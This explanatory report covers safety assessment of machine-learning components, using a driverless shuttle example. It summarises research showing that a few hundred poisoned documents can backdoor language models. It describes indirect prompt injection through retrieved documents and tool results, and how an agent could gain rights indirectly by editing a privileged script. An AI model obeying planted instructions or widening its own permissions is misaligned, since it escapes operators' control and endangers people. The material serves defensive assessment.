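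EASA also asks for the expected distribution of each condition's values, as well as its range, but the researchers could provide this only for constants because the rest depends on data not yet collected. Their table format also cannot show that one range depends on another, such as a lower speed limit for the shuttle in poor light. They judged that they fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. They do not report whether a network developed from the new domain gives better advice, so the case provides evidence for traceability but not yet for safety.

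### Data requirements, collection and labelling

Once the conditions are clear, the engineers can specify the data. AMLAS uses four properties, here with possible defects in the shuttle's data:

| Property | What the assessor checks | Possible defect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The examples match the conditions of use. | The images come from a lorry, whose camera sits much higher. |
| Completeness | The examples cover the range of conditions. | No image shows a wheelchair user at dusk. |
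| Accuracy | The values and labels are correct. | Labellers skip people who are partly hidden. |
| Balance | Each important condition has enough examples. | Nearly everyone in the images wears light clothing. |

EASA's list overlaps with this one and adds, among other things, that the manufacturer must be able to trace the data to its origin and show that nothing corrupted it in storage or transmission.

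Completeness is especially hard to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and adding a condition with ten levels would make it 168,560. Few practical datasets could cover every combination. An assessor should ask which combinations are missing and why the developers consider the gaps acceptable. EASA expects the answer to depend largely on expert judgement, partly because reliable information on how often each condition occurs is hard to get.

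A large dataset can still be unbalanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. They argue that the developers should have set an explicit requirement for balance between the sexes, since doctors would use the model for both.

Engineers can introduce further errors when they collect and clean data. EASA's examples include using different cameras in development and operation, taking all data from one source, and removing supposed outliers. In the shuttle project, a script that deletes very dark images as faulty might remove most of the images of pedestrians at night. Some cases, such as a child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous to stage, so developers simulate them and have to show that the simulation is close enough to reality. An assessor should ask for a log of all these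 choices.

Labels deserve separate attention because engineers use them both to train the model and to score it. If labellers always skip people behind parked cars, the detector learns to ignore them, and the test counts this as correct. The labelling method can make a large difference. In a study of eye scans by Krause and colleagues, cited by Hawkins and colleagues, the same model had 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. An assessor can ask for the labelling instructions, measure how often labellers disagree, and have an independent expert relabel a sample.

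### Training objective and training

In supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, a cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that cost. A common form is:

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them, and wᵢ is the weight of that example. If all weights are equal, missing a person directly in front of the shuttle may carry no greater penalty than missing someone on the far pavement. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, though both are single errors.

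An assessor should therefore ask how the penalties and the detection threshold (the score above which the detector reports a person) relate to the hazards. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false alarms, and each false alarm may throw a standing passenger to the floor. A data scientist might choose the threshold that gives the best overall test performance without realising that this is a safety decision. AMLAS includes a development log in which developers record and justify such choices.

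Training can also produce a model that fits its examples too closely, including their noise, and does poorly on new ones. This is called overfitting. Developers can try to reduce it, for example by stopping training early, but they can only tell whether this worked by testing the model on data it was not trained on.

### Evaluation on separate data

EASA requires manufacturers to keep training, validation and test data separate. In AMLAS, the developers have their own test data, and a different team also collects verification data that the developers never see. Hawkins and colleagues separate the teams because developers can nearly always fix a known failure by training on that example, but the model may still fail in similar situations. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, including rare combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong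 side of the road.

Training and test datasets can overlap by accident. The shuttle's camera might take ten images a second, and consecutive images are almost identical. If the developers split the images at random, nearly every test image will have a close copy in the training data, and the detector will score better than it should. Splitting them by day or by place would be safer. An assessor needs to know how the developers split the data and whether the test set is large enough to give statistically reliable results.

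Engineers cannot verify some requirements on the model alone. The half-second in the shuttle's braking calculation depends on the computer that runs the detector, so they have to measure it on the complete AI component.

### A fire detector moves to another room

Evidence from this chain applies to a model under particular conditions. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators give an example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). A nuclear operator uses a computer-vision model to detect fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role, and wants to use it in a room with safety-related equipment. The regulators advise considering the new operating conditions, the model's limitations and its performance in the new environment.

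Suppose, for illustration, that the model detects 99% of fires with open flames and 60% of smouldering fires, and that 95% of the test fires in the auxiliary building had open flames. The overall detection rate there was then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. In the equipment room, where overheated cables are the main concern, only 30% of fires are likely to have open flames. The expected rate for the same model is therefore 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.60, or about 72%. The true rate could be even lower, because the room may have different lighting and camera positions.

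The 97% figure can't support the new use, although the regulators do not say the old evidence is void. The records of how the developers trained the model remain valid, but the safety requirement, the operational design domain, the relevance of the data and the test results all need to be reviewed again. The safety requirement will probably be stricter, since a missed fire could now disable equipment that protects the reactor.

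### Bought-in models and poisoned data

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model that another company trained. The supplier may disclose little about the model's data, labels or training objective, which limits how well an assessor can examine them. The assessor can still examine the requirement, the operational design domain, any further training by the developers, and the finished component's performance.

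The assessor should first ask the supplier for the missing information and record what remains unknown. For outside data, EASA lets a manufacturer treat a later point in the supply chain as the origin if it explains how the data was managed up to that point. If the supplier explains nothing, this is little help, and the assessor should insist on tests with new, unpublished data from the intended conditions, because the supplier may have trained the model on any public test set. The contract should also fix the model version and require notice of changes, or the supplier could replace the model after the tests.

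Good test results will not fully make up for the missing records, so it is sensible to rely less on the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that trust depends on the wider architecture. For example, an undocumented model might describe the street to the shuttle's supervisor but have no control over the brakes. For some uses, the model should be rejected. EASA will not initially accept supervised learning in airborne items at the two highest assurance levels, even when the model is documented.

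Missing records also make it harder to rule out data poisoning, in which someone deliberately alters training data to change a model's behaviour. The change may appear only when an input contains a particular feature. Ordinary test data probably won't contain that feature, so a poisoned model can pass testing. Every outside source carries this risk, including public websites, labelling contractors and bought-in models.

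A small amount of bad data can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviours were fairly simple, and the result may not hold for much larger models. Still, an assessor should not accept the size of a dataset as protection. Better evidence would be records of where the data came from, who could alter it, and how the developers would detect a change.

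### Drift and retraining

Even a sound chain of evidence can go out of date. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call it "data drift" when the original data no longer represents the data in operation, and "model drift" when the model no longer matches what it is meant to represent. For example, if the hospital on the shuttle's route opens a rehabilitation clinic, many more people on crutches and in wheelchairs will cross the road. An assessor should ask how the operator would notice such a change, and at what point the operator would restrict or stop the service.

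The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but this can introduce new biases or overfitting. Suppose the old detector missed 20 of 1,000 people in a test, including one of the 40 wheelchair users, and the retrained one misses 15, including ten of the wheelchair users. The retrained detector misses fewer people overall, but it makes the shuttle more dangerous for wheelchair users, the people the retraining was meant to help.

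A retrained model is a new model, and the old test results are from the previous version. Change control should therefore prevent anyone from installing the new model until it has been tested and approved. The record should identify the data and settings used to produce each version, and the operator should be able to restore the previous version. The verification team may also need new test data if the developers have learned what was in the old test set.

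The amount of work depends on where the change enters the chain:

| Change to the shuttle | Where reassessment starts |
|---|---|
| Higher speed or a new route | System hazards and the safety requirement |
| A different camera | Operational design domain of the detector |
| New training images for the same conditions | Data requirements, collection and labelling |
| Different error weights | Training objective |
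| The same model on a different computer | Evaluation of the complete AI component |

In each case, the assessor also has to repeat the later steps that depend on the change. Retraining the detector can affect connected parts even when the detector passes all its tests.

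## Operating inputs and the model

A well-trained detector can still miss a pedestrian if the images that reach it are wrong, late or unlike its training data. An assessor therefore has to follow an input from the street to the model's output and look for faults along the way. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sandia National Laboratories in the US does this. Sandia treats every data flow on the path as an interface that assessors can test for weaknesses, and looks at the effect on the model's output.

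### From the street to the model

Between the shuttle's camera and the detector, an image passes through preparation software, which crops and rescales it, and an interface.

| Step | Possible fault | What happens in the shuttle | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Noise, slow drift, dirt, complete failure | A person fades into the background. | Photograph a known target at the depot every morning. |
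| Preprocessing | Rescaling or colour order that differs from training | People look thinner than in the training images. | Run the same raw images through the training software and the shuttle's software, and compare. |
| Interface | Lost, repeated or late images | The detector reports where the person used to be. | Attach a time and a serial number to every image. |
| Model | Wrong output for a sound image | The detector reports nobody. | Test on labelled images. |

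Interface faults are easy to overlook because each image can look perfect. The engineers allowed half a second between the camera taking an image and the brakes engaging. If an overloaded computer adds 0.3 seconds, the shuttle covers 8 metres before it starts to brake. That leaves 7 of the 15 metres for braking, and the shuttle hits the person at about 5.5 metres per second. A frozen image is worse, because if the interface keeps sending the last picture of an empty lane, the detector will correctly report that the picture contains nobody even when someone is in the lane.

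An attacker may not need a sophisticated attack to defeat the detector. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace the saved model file or change a threshold in a configuration file. A careless engineer could do the same by accident.

A fault at one step also makes errors more likely at the next. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, warns that a model is more likely to behave unexpectedly when another component has failed, because its training data probably contained few such cases. Adelard therefore wants the training data to cover sensor noise, drift and failure as well as normal readings.

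A reading can also be correct and still fall outside the training conditions. A porter might push a hospital bed with a drip stand attached across the road. The camera records the scene sharply, so no check on the camera will raise an alarm, but the detector's training data contains no similar examples. Smith and colleagues look for such gaps by comparing the training and test data with a sample from actual use. For the shuttle, this could mean recording several weeks of images on the route.

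The model might not give a low confidence score when an input is unfamiliar. Adelard found little evidence that these scores correspond to the probability of a correct output, and advises operators not to rely on them.

### Triggering conditions

For cars, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while everything works as built. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in what the engineers specified or in how well the function performs.

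In this standard, a triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system or leaves it unable to cope with foreseeable misuse. The underlying weakness is always present but causes no harm until the condition occurs. For example, a shuttle's specification might mention only people who stand or walk, an omission that could cause harm if somebody sat in the road.

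Reflective clothing is an example from real vehicles. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned that clothes which make people stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking. In the underlying study, Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy, both without street lighting and with two levels of it, according to the magazine Safety+Health. Two of the three vehicles hit the dummy in most of the trials. The motoring site carsales reported that some systems did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips than when it wore plain black.

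Three models are too few to show how common the problem is, and results vary. The motoring organisation AAA found that pedestrian braking systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in its 2019 tests and 60% of them in 2025. But the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

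ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and search for unknown ones by analysis and testing. For the shuttle, an assessor can ask what street conditions each step of the input path might handle badly. Low sun could blind the sensor, and cropping could remove a child at the edge of the picture. The engineers should then have a test result for each condition identified. Suppose 1 in 50 people on the route at night wears a reflective jacket and the detector misses half of them. That condition alone makes it miss 1% of people at night, which could be easy to overlook in an overall score.

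### User text, retrieved documents and tool results

The inputs to a system built on a language model can go wrong in many ways, as camera images can. For example, a supervisor in the shuttle's control room might ask an assistant of this kind whether shuttle 3 may run today. The assistant's software retrieves the operating rules and calls a maintenance tool that returns the state of the radar brake. The model then receives the question, the rules and the tool's reply as one long text.

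Nothing in that text reliably separates information from instructions. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore change what the model does, even though whoever wrote it has no authority over the shuttle. This is called indirect prompt injection. An assessor should treat the three sources as separate channels, because they fail differently and are controlled by different people.

| Channel | Who can influence it | Ordinary fault | Hostile input |
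|---|---|---|---|
| User text | The supervisor | The question names the wrong shuttle. | A user tries to talk the model out of its rules. |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the document store | The search returns last year's rules. | Someone plants a sentence saying that the brake rule no longer applies. |
| Tool results | The maintenance database and everyone who writes to it | The tool times out and returns nothing, which the model reports as "no faults". | The comment field of a fault report contains an instruction. |

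Good results for one channel are not evidence about the others. A tester could ask the assistant a thousand differently worded questions and never learn what it does with an empty tool reply. A better method is to change one channel while keeping the other two fixed, and then try combinations, such as outdated rules with a vague question. An agent's tool results may also include the effects of its earlier actions, which tests with fixed inputs cannot reproduce.

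The model can also invent an answer when all three channels are sound. Adelard does not expect developers to eliminate invented answers from language models and wants the wider system to catch them. If the assistant wrongly reports that a radar brake is working, an investigator needs to know whether the tool returned bad data or the model misreported good data. The operator should therefore log the content of each channel separately.

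### What tests of the model can establish

A fixed model like the detector normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so its failures are systematic, like those of ordinary software. But nobody can list the images on which it fails, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. The randomness comes from which street image the detector receives next. A failure rate therefore describes a model together with a particular population of inputs, as with the fire detector.

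Developers can't test every input. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Testers of conventional software have the same problem, so they concentrate on boundaries. For the shuttle's zone check, they would test a person just inside the danger zone and another just outside, and could reasonably trust the software between boundaries. Adelard explains that this reasoning may fail for AI, where testers have found defects far from any expected boundary.

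A test on a good sample can still estimate how often the model errs on inputs like those in the sample. It can also show whether a new version does better than the old one, and a single failure disproves a claim that the model never fails. However, if developers split one dataset into training and test data, the test won't reveal flaws that affect the whole dataset.

The test data also limits which errors a test can measure. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a model, proposed for use in the nuclear industry, that sorts X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "with defects". Its developers train and test it on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. The test can show how many defects the model finds, but not how often it would send a sound weld for further inspection.

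### Error per image and error per encounter

The shuttle's camera takes ten images a second, or one per metre at full speed. While the gap to a pedestrian closes from 25 metres to 15, the detector receives ten images of him, and the shuttle can start braking in time if the detector finds him in any one of them. Suppose the detector misses people in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing him in all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

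Independence is a poor assumption here, because ten images taken within a second show the same coat against the same background in the same light. If the coat causes the misses, the detector may miss the man in all ten images or in none. It then fails in 10% of encounters, even though its error rate per image is the same.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let p be the detector's miss rate for one particular encounter, which depends on the person, the light and so on, and let k be the number of images. If misses are independent within each encounter, the share of encounters in which the detector misses every image is:

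P(all k missed) = E[pᵏ]

E stands for the average over all encounters. Suppose the detector misses 90% of the images of 8% of people, and about 3% of the images of everyone else. The average miss rate per image is again 10%, but the share of encounters with ten misses is now about 0.08 × 0.9^10 = 2.8%, or roughly one in 36. Nearly all of these failures involve the 8% of people who are hard to detect.

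An assessor should therefore ask for results that count each encounter once. They should also ask how many detections it takes to apply the brakes. If one is enough and the detector wrongly reports a person in 1 of every 1,000 images, the shuttle will brake when no one is there about every 100 seconds. To prevent this, the engineers will probably require detections in several images, which makes missed encounters more likely.

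The other proposal in ONR's account raises a similar issue. A model estimates how runny radioactive sludge is from camera footage of falling drops, and the preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. If the model were right about 80% of drops, and its errors were independent, it would meet the target in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90% of sets. If all its errors came from a misted camera that spoiled all three drops in a set, it would meet the target in 80% of sets.

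### The rule of three

Suppose the verification team stages n encounters and the detector fails in none of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the detector fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

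n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 encounters are too few to show it.

The rule requires few test cases when the target is modest. The developers of the weld model aim to detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. That allows a miss rate of 10%, so about 3/0.1 = 30 test defects with no misses would be enough (29 by the exact formula). The small number helps because manufacturers of nuclear components produce few defective welds to test on.

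Demanding targets require far more testing. To show that the shuttle's detector fails in at most one of 100,000 encounters, the team needs 300,000 encounters without a failure, which takes 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

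All of this holds only if the encounters are independent and representative of actual use, the model stays the same, and someone notices every failure. A team that stages 30,000 encounters and collects 300,000 images has n = 30,000, so its bound is one in 10,000. If the same 50 actors appear throughout, even that bound is too optimistic, because the public varies much more in build and clothing.

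### The regulators' statement and the replies

In September 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They concluded that it is difficult to trust such a component with a function at any level of integrity. They also thought it impossible to gain significant assurance of most AI systems from testing alone. Their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, but the statement matters because probabilistic risk models of nuclear plants are built from the failure probabilities of components.

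Researchers had by then proposed several ways to calculate such a figure. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. In simplified form, they divide the possible inputs into many small regions and calculate:

pmi = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

Here pmi is the probability of misclassification per random input, wᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in region i, and uᵢ is the share of that region's inputs that the model gets wrong. The weights wᵢ come from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs. The error shares uᵢ come from robustness tests, which make small changes to an input and check whether the output changes. An earlier version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through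 Robustness Evaluation* (2021), compares pmi to the probability of failure per demand that engineers use for conventional protection systems.

Dong and colleagues tried their method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method needs an operational profile that is accurate and stays accurate, which is hard to obtain for camera images. It also assumes that very similar inputs have the same correct answer, and it applies to classifiers whose training is finished. It gives an error rate per input, so someone would still have to work out the shuttle's error rate per encounter.

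Bayesian methods try to reduce the amount of testing by giving credit for other evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a conservative form. The assessor states only a partial belief, based on evidence from development, and then assumes the least favourable case that fits it. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the detector fails in at most one of a million encounters. The least favourable case puts the other 10% just above the target of one in 100,000. After 100,000 encounters without a failure, confidence that the detector meets the target rises to about 96%:

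(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

The probability of such a run without failures is 0.905 at the first failure rate and 0.368 at the second. Under the rule of three, the same target required 300,000 encounters, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the rule's 95% is a property of the test and the 96% is a degree of belief.

The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, which is the weak point. Adelard argues that good development practice is less reassuring for AI than for conventional software, because engineers cannot trace their intentions into the trained model's behaviour. The method also assumes independent trials and a constant operational profile. Its developers warn that standard starting assumptions can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. With the Jeffreys prior, a common choice, the upper bound on the failure probability after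 n tests without a failure is about 1.9/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies statistical reliability assessment to language models. In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (2026), Valiaveedu suggests collecting failure probabilities separately for each range of an input, such as 70 to 72 degrees, in a form that fits the risk models used for nuclear plants. His table of failure probabilities is still an empty template. The idea also suits a temperature reading better than a street scene, which has no single range.

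These methods do calculate a figure, so the regulators are wrong if they meant that nobody can calculate one at all. Their statement is easier to defend as a judgement about demanding uses, because each method depends on an operational profile and an independence assumption, and the lower the target, the harder it is to show that both hold closely enough.

By 2026 the regulators had not adopted any of these methods as a solution, though ONR had become more open to AI in some uses. In March, Adelard told ONR that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. ONR's own account in April, which is not a formal regulatory position, summarises research that has found no suitable way to assure AI where failure would have serious consequences. But ONR sees signs that the right system architecture may be enough to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.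 In the United States, the NRC still presents the 2024 paper as a set of guiding principles and considers its existing rules generally sufficient for AI. An OECD project has worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants (*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, Nuclear News, 2026).

ONR's discussions also covered a case where the architecture has to make up for a mediocre model. The model visually identifies certain items of nuclear waste, currently with a detection performance of about 80%, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the items it picks. The manual process this system would replace puts no items in the wrong category, and the companies want the new system to match that. An assessor should ask what happens to the items the model misses, since the gamma detector never checks them.

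## Outputs and the people, equipment and processes they affect

The harm from a model's error depends on what happens to the output. An assessor therefore has to find out what actions each output triggers, whether anything limits those actions, and which people, equipment or processes they could affect.

### Outputs that inform, recommend, command and act

Adelard grades AI in nuclear plants by autonomy. The levels range from "information" and "advice", where the AI's output informs or recommends, to "limited control" and "full autonomy", where the AI issues commands or acts on its own.

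| The output | What happens next | In the shuttle service | An error that is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | A person reads it and decides what to do. | The supervisor's screen marks a person 30 metres ahead. | The screen leaves someone out. |
| Recommends | A person accepts or rejects a proposed action. | A planning tool suggests taking shuttle 3 out of service. | The suggestion is plausible but rests on a bad reason. |
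| Commands | Equipment carries it out without waiting for a person. | The zone check sends a stop signal. | The signal flickers on and off as the image changes slightly. |
| Acts | The AI component plans and carries out a series of steps. | A software agent reschedules the fleet and books repairs. | Each step is harmless, but together they do harm. |

The errors get harder to anticipate towards the bottom of the table. People can usually check information against another source, but Adelard considers the reasons behind advice much harder to examine. Engineers can list the ways a simple command can be wrong, such as a flow setting that is too high or too low, even if they cannot predict when it will be wrong. Nobody can list every sequence of steps that a fully autonomous system might choose, so a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects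 full autonomy only where every possible behaviour is safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space. It wants researchers to develop assurance methods for the lower levels of autonomy first.

The classification depends on how people and machines use the output, whatever the developer calls it. Adelard classifies software that highlights people in a security camera's picture as advice, although the software only draws attention to something already on the screen. One model can also have several kinds of output. The shuttle's detector could both mark people on the supervisor's screen and trigger the brakes, and the assessor would have to examine each output separately.

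### The nuclear regulators' four regions

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC combine the degree of autonomy with the significance of a failure, which gives four regions:

| | AI assists a person who decides | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3, such as tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised |

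Developers may have the most freedom in region 1. The regulators offer the chart as one way to think about risk and do not claim it measures risk. ONR still used the same two dimensions in 2026, describing its aim as a gradual move towards applications with more autonomy and more serious consequences of failure. It knew of only a few AI systems in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

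Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in the time available to check an output. In region 3, someone can verify the output before anyone acts on it, but an error they miss could remain in a safety system's design for years. In region 4, a check may be possible but take too long, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust part of the system must handle its failures.

An assessor can compare how soon an output takes effect with how long a person needs to check it. The shuttle has to brake within half a second of the camera taking an image, but the supervisor needs 2 seconds to see a person and send a stop command, so the supervisor cannot check the detector's output before the shuttle has to brake. A proposed timetable for the next day leaves a whole evening for checking.

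The number of outputs also affects how well people can check them. Suppose a planning tool proposes 200 maintenance changes a week, and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours. An engineer with 40 hours can check 80, and the other 120 either wait or go through unchecked. If they go through, most of the tool's outputs are no better protected than those in region 4, even though the tool is classified in region 3. This is a realistic danger, since Adelard notes that companies may adopt AI to increase throughput or to use less skilled staff. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief on nuclear weapons, similarly warns that the speed of AI could turn operators into mere observers. Even with enough time, a person's ability to spot an error depends on the human interface.

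Even a model that usually fails can be useful if there is time to check its outputs and a reliable way to do so. Adelard gives the example of AI that proposes engineering designs. It needs to produce only one good design among many bad ones, provided that conventional methods can identify the good one.

### Limiting outputs with conventional technology

When a check would come too late, engineers can restrict what the AI component's outputs are able to do.

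A *range limit* keeps an output between a lowest and a highest value. It can be a cap in conventional software or a physical constraint, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow. Range limits ensure safety on their own only if every combination of permitted values is safe. Suppose an AI component adjusts the shuttle's ride for comfort and may choose any speed up to 10 metres per second and any braking strength from 1 to 5 metres per second squared. The shuttle stops within 4.5 metres when it brakes most gently from 3 metres per second, and within 10 metres when it brakes hardest from full speed. But it needs 50 metres to stop from full speed with the gentlest braking, so it would hit anyone 30 metres ahead who did not move, even though both values are within their ranges.

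An *interlock* blocks an action unless some condition is true. The shuttle's doors, for example, might open only when the wheels are still. The interlock needs a reliable reading of that condition, and it has to cover every route to the action. If a broken cable makes the wheel sensor read zero, a badly designed interlock will let the doors open while the shuttle is moving at full speed. Engineers should design it to treat a missing reading as movement. They also have to decide who may bypass it for repairs, and how people will notice if it is still bypassed afterwards.

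*Restricted permissions* serve the same purpose for software agents. The agent that books the shuttle's repairs might be able to read fault reports and create work orders, but not close those orders. Software outside the model has to enforce this limit, because other text that reaches the model can override an instruction never to close an order. The assessor also has to look for permissions the agent could gain indirectly. If the agent can edit a script that runs every night with an administrator's rights, it effectively has those rights too.

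The last kind of limit is a *simple controller that takes over* when the system reaches a set boundary. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. The controller does not have to do the AI component's job. The shuttle's radar brake cannot tell a person from a rubbish bin, but it only has to stop the shuttle, and engineers can use conventional methods to verify that it does.

The controller has to take over while there is still room to act. For a brake, the necessary distance is:

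d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the braking strength. On a dry road the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop, as before, and the radar brake triggers at 20 metres. In rain, with braking at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 22 metres. The radar brake would work as designed, but the shuttle would still hit the person at about 3 metres per second. A range limit that caps the speed at 9 metres per second could solve this, because the shuttle would then stop in 18 metres even in the rain.

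The controller also needs its own information about the street, because if it relied on the detector, it would miss the same people. It must also be able to override the AI component's commands. This was one of the obstacles in the Uber car, whose brake module could not rank commands from two systems. The controller also needs a safe state to move to. Adelard expects most takeovers from AI to end with a person in charge, since a conventional system can rarely do the same task. Stopping is usually safe enough for a shuttle, except on a level crossing, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the AI component. Without one, the shuttle might brake, release the brakes and accelerate towards the same person again.

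All four limits have drawbacks. Adelard points out that tight limits make a system easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using AI. If the radar brake triggered at 60 metres, the shuttle would rarely hit anyone, but it would barely move on a busy street.

### Why a permitted output can still be wrong

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that limiting an AI component's outputs could eliminate the consequences of unexpected failures. This works only if every permitted output is safe in every situation, which is rare outside simple systems. A speed of 5 metres per second is normally acceptable anywhere on the shuttle's route, but it is unsafe when a child is standing 2 metres ahead. Similarly, the repair agent may have permission to postpone any work order, including one for the radar brake.

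Most limits also work only when the AI component produces an output. When the detector misses the man in the dark coat, it sends no stop signal, so a limit has no value to cap or action to block. The radar brake can help because it monitors the street instead of the detector's output. An assessor should therefore check whether each limit would have any effect if the AI component produced no output.

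An AI component may be useless even when every output it is permitted to produce is safe. Adelard observes that a random number generator would also meet this condition. The developers still have to show that the AI component is preferable to a conventional one.

### Who and what is exposed

Different errors harm different people and objects. Missing an object or person with the shuttle's detector endangers pedestrians, cyclists, guide dogs and parked cars, while a false alarm is more likely to harm standing passengers or a motorcyclist close behind.

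An assessor's list of affected people should also include those the AI protects. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe AI that replaces operators who handle hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The AI might damage the glove box, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the operators avoid.

For people at risk from road vehicles, ISO 26262 provides three ratings:

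| Rating | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could someone be hurt? | S0: no injury<br>S1: light or moderate<br>S2: severe, survival probable<br>S3: survival uncertain, or fatal |
| Exposure | How often is the vehicle in a situation where the hazard could cause harm? | E0: practically never<br>E1: very rarely<br>E2: under 1% of operating time<br>E3: 1–10%<br>E4: over 10% |
| Controllability | Could the people involved still avoid the harm? | C0: generally yes<br>C1: at least 99% of them could<br>C2: at least 90%<br>C3: fewer than 90% |

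Engineers look up the combination in a table to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously they have to develop and test the function. If no rating is zero, adding the three ratings gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

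Although the standard covers only malfunctions, the three questions are just as useful when a working detector misses someone. For a driverless shuttle, controllability depends mostly on the pedestrian, because there is no driver and the supervisor may react too slowly. The ratings cover only injuries to people, so damage to equipment or the environment needs a separate scale.

### The same detector at 10 and 50 km/h

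Suppose two operators buy the same shuttle with the same detector. One runs it at 10 km/h in front of a hospital entrance, and the other runs it at 50 km/h on a public road. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so the second shuttle has (50/10)² = 25 times as much.

| | 10 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of a 3-tonne shuttle | 12 kilojoules | 289 kilojoules |
| Stopping distance, with a half-second delay | 2.2 metres | 26 metres |
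| Time for a person 15 metres ahead to get out of the way if the shuttle does not brake | 5.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Result if only the radar brake responds, at 20 metres | Stops about 19 metres short | Hits the person at 16 km/h |

The detector's original requirement was to report a person by the time the shuttle was 15 metres away. A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h would still hit people at about 38 km/h, even if the detector met this requirement every time.

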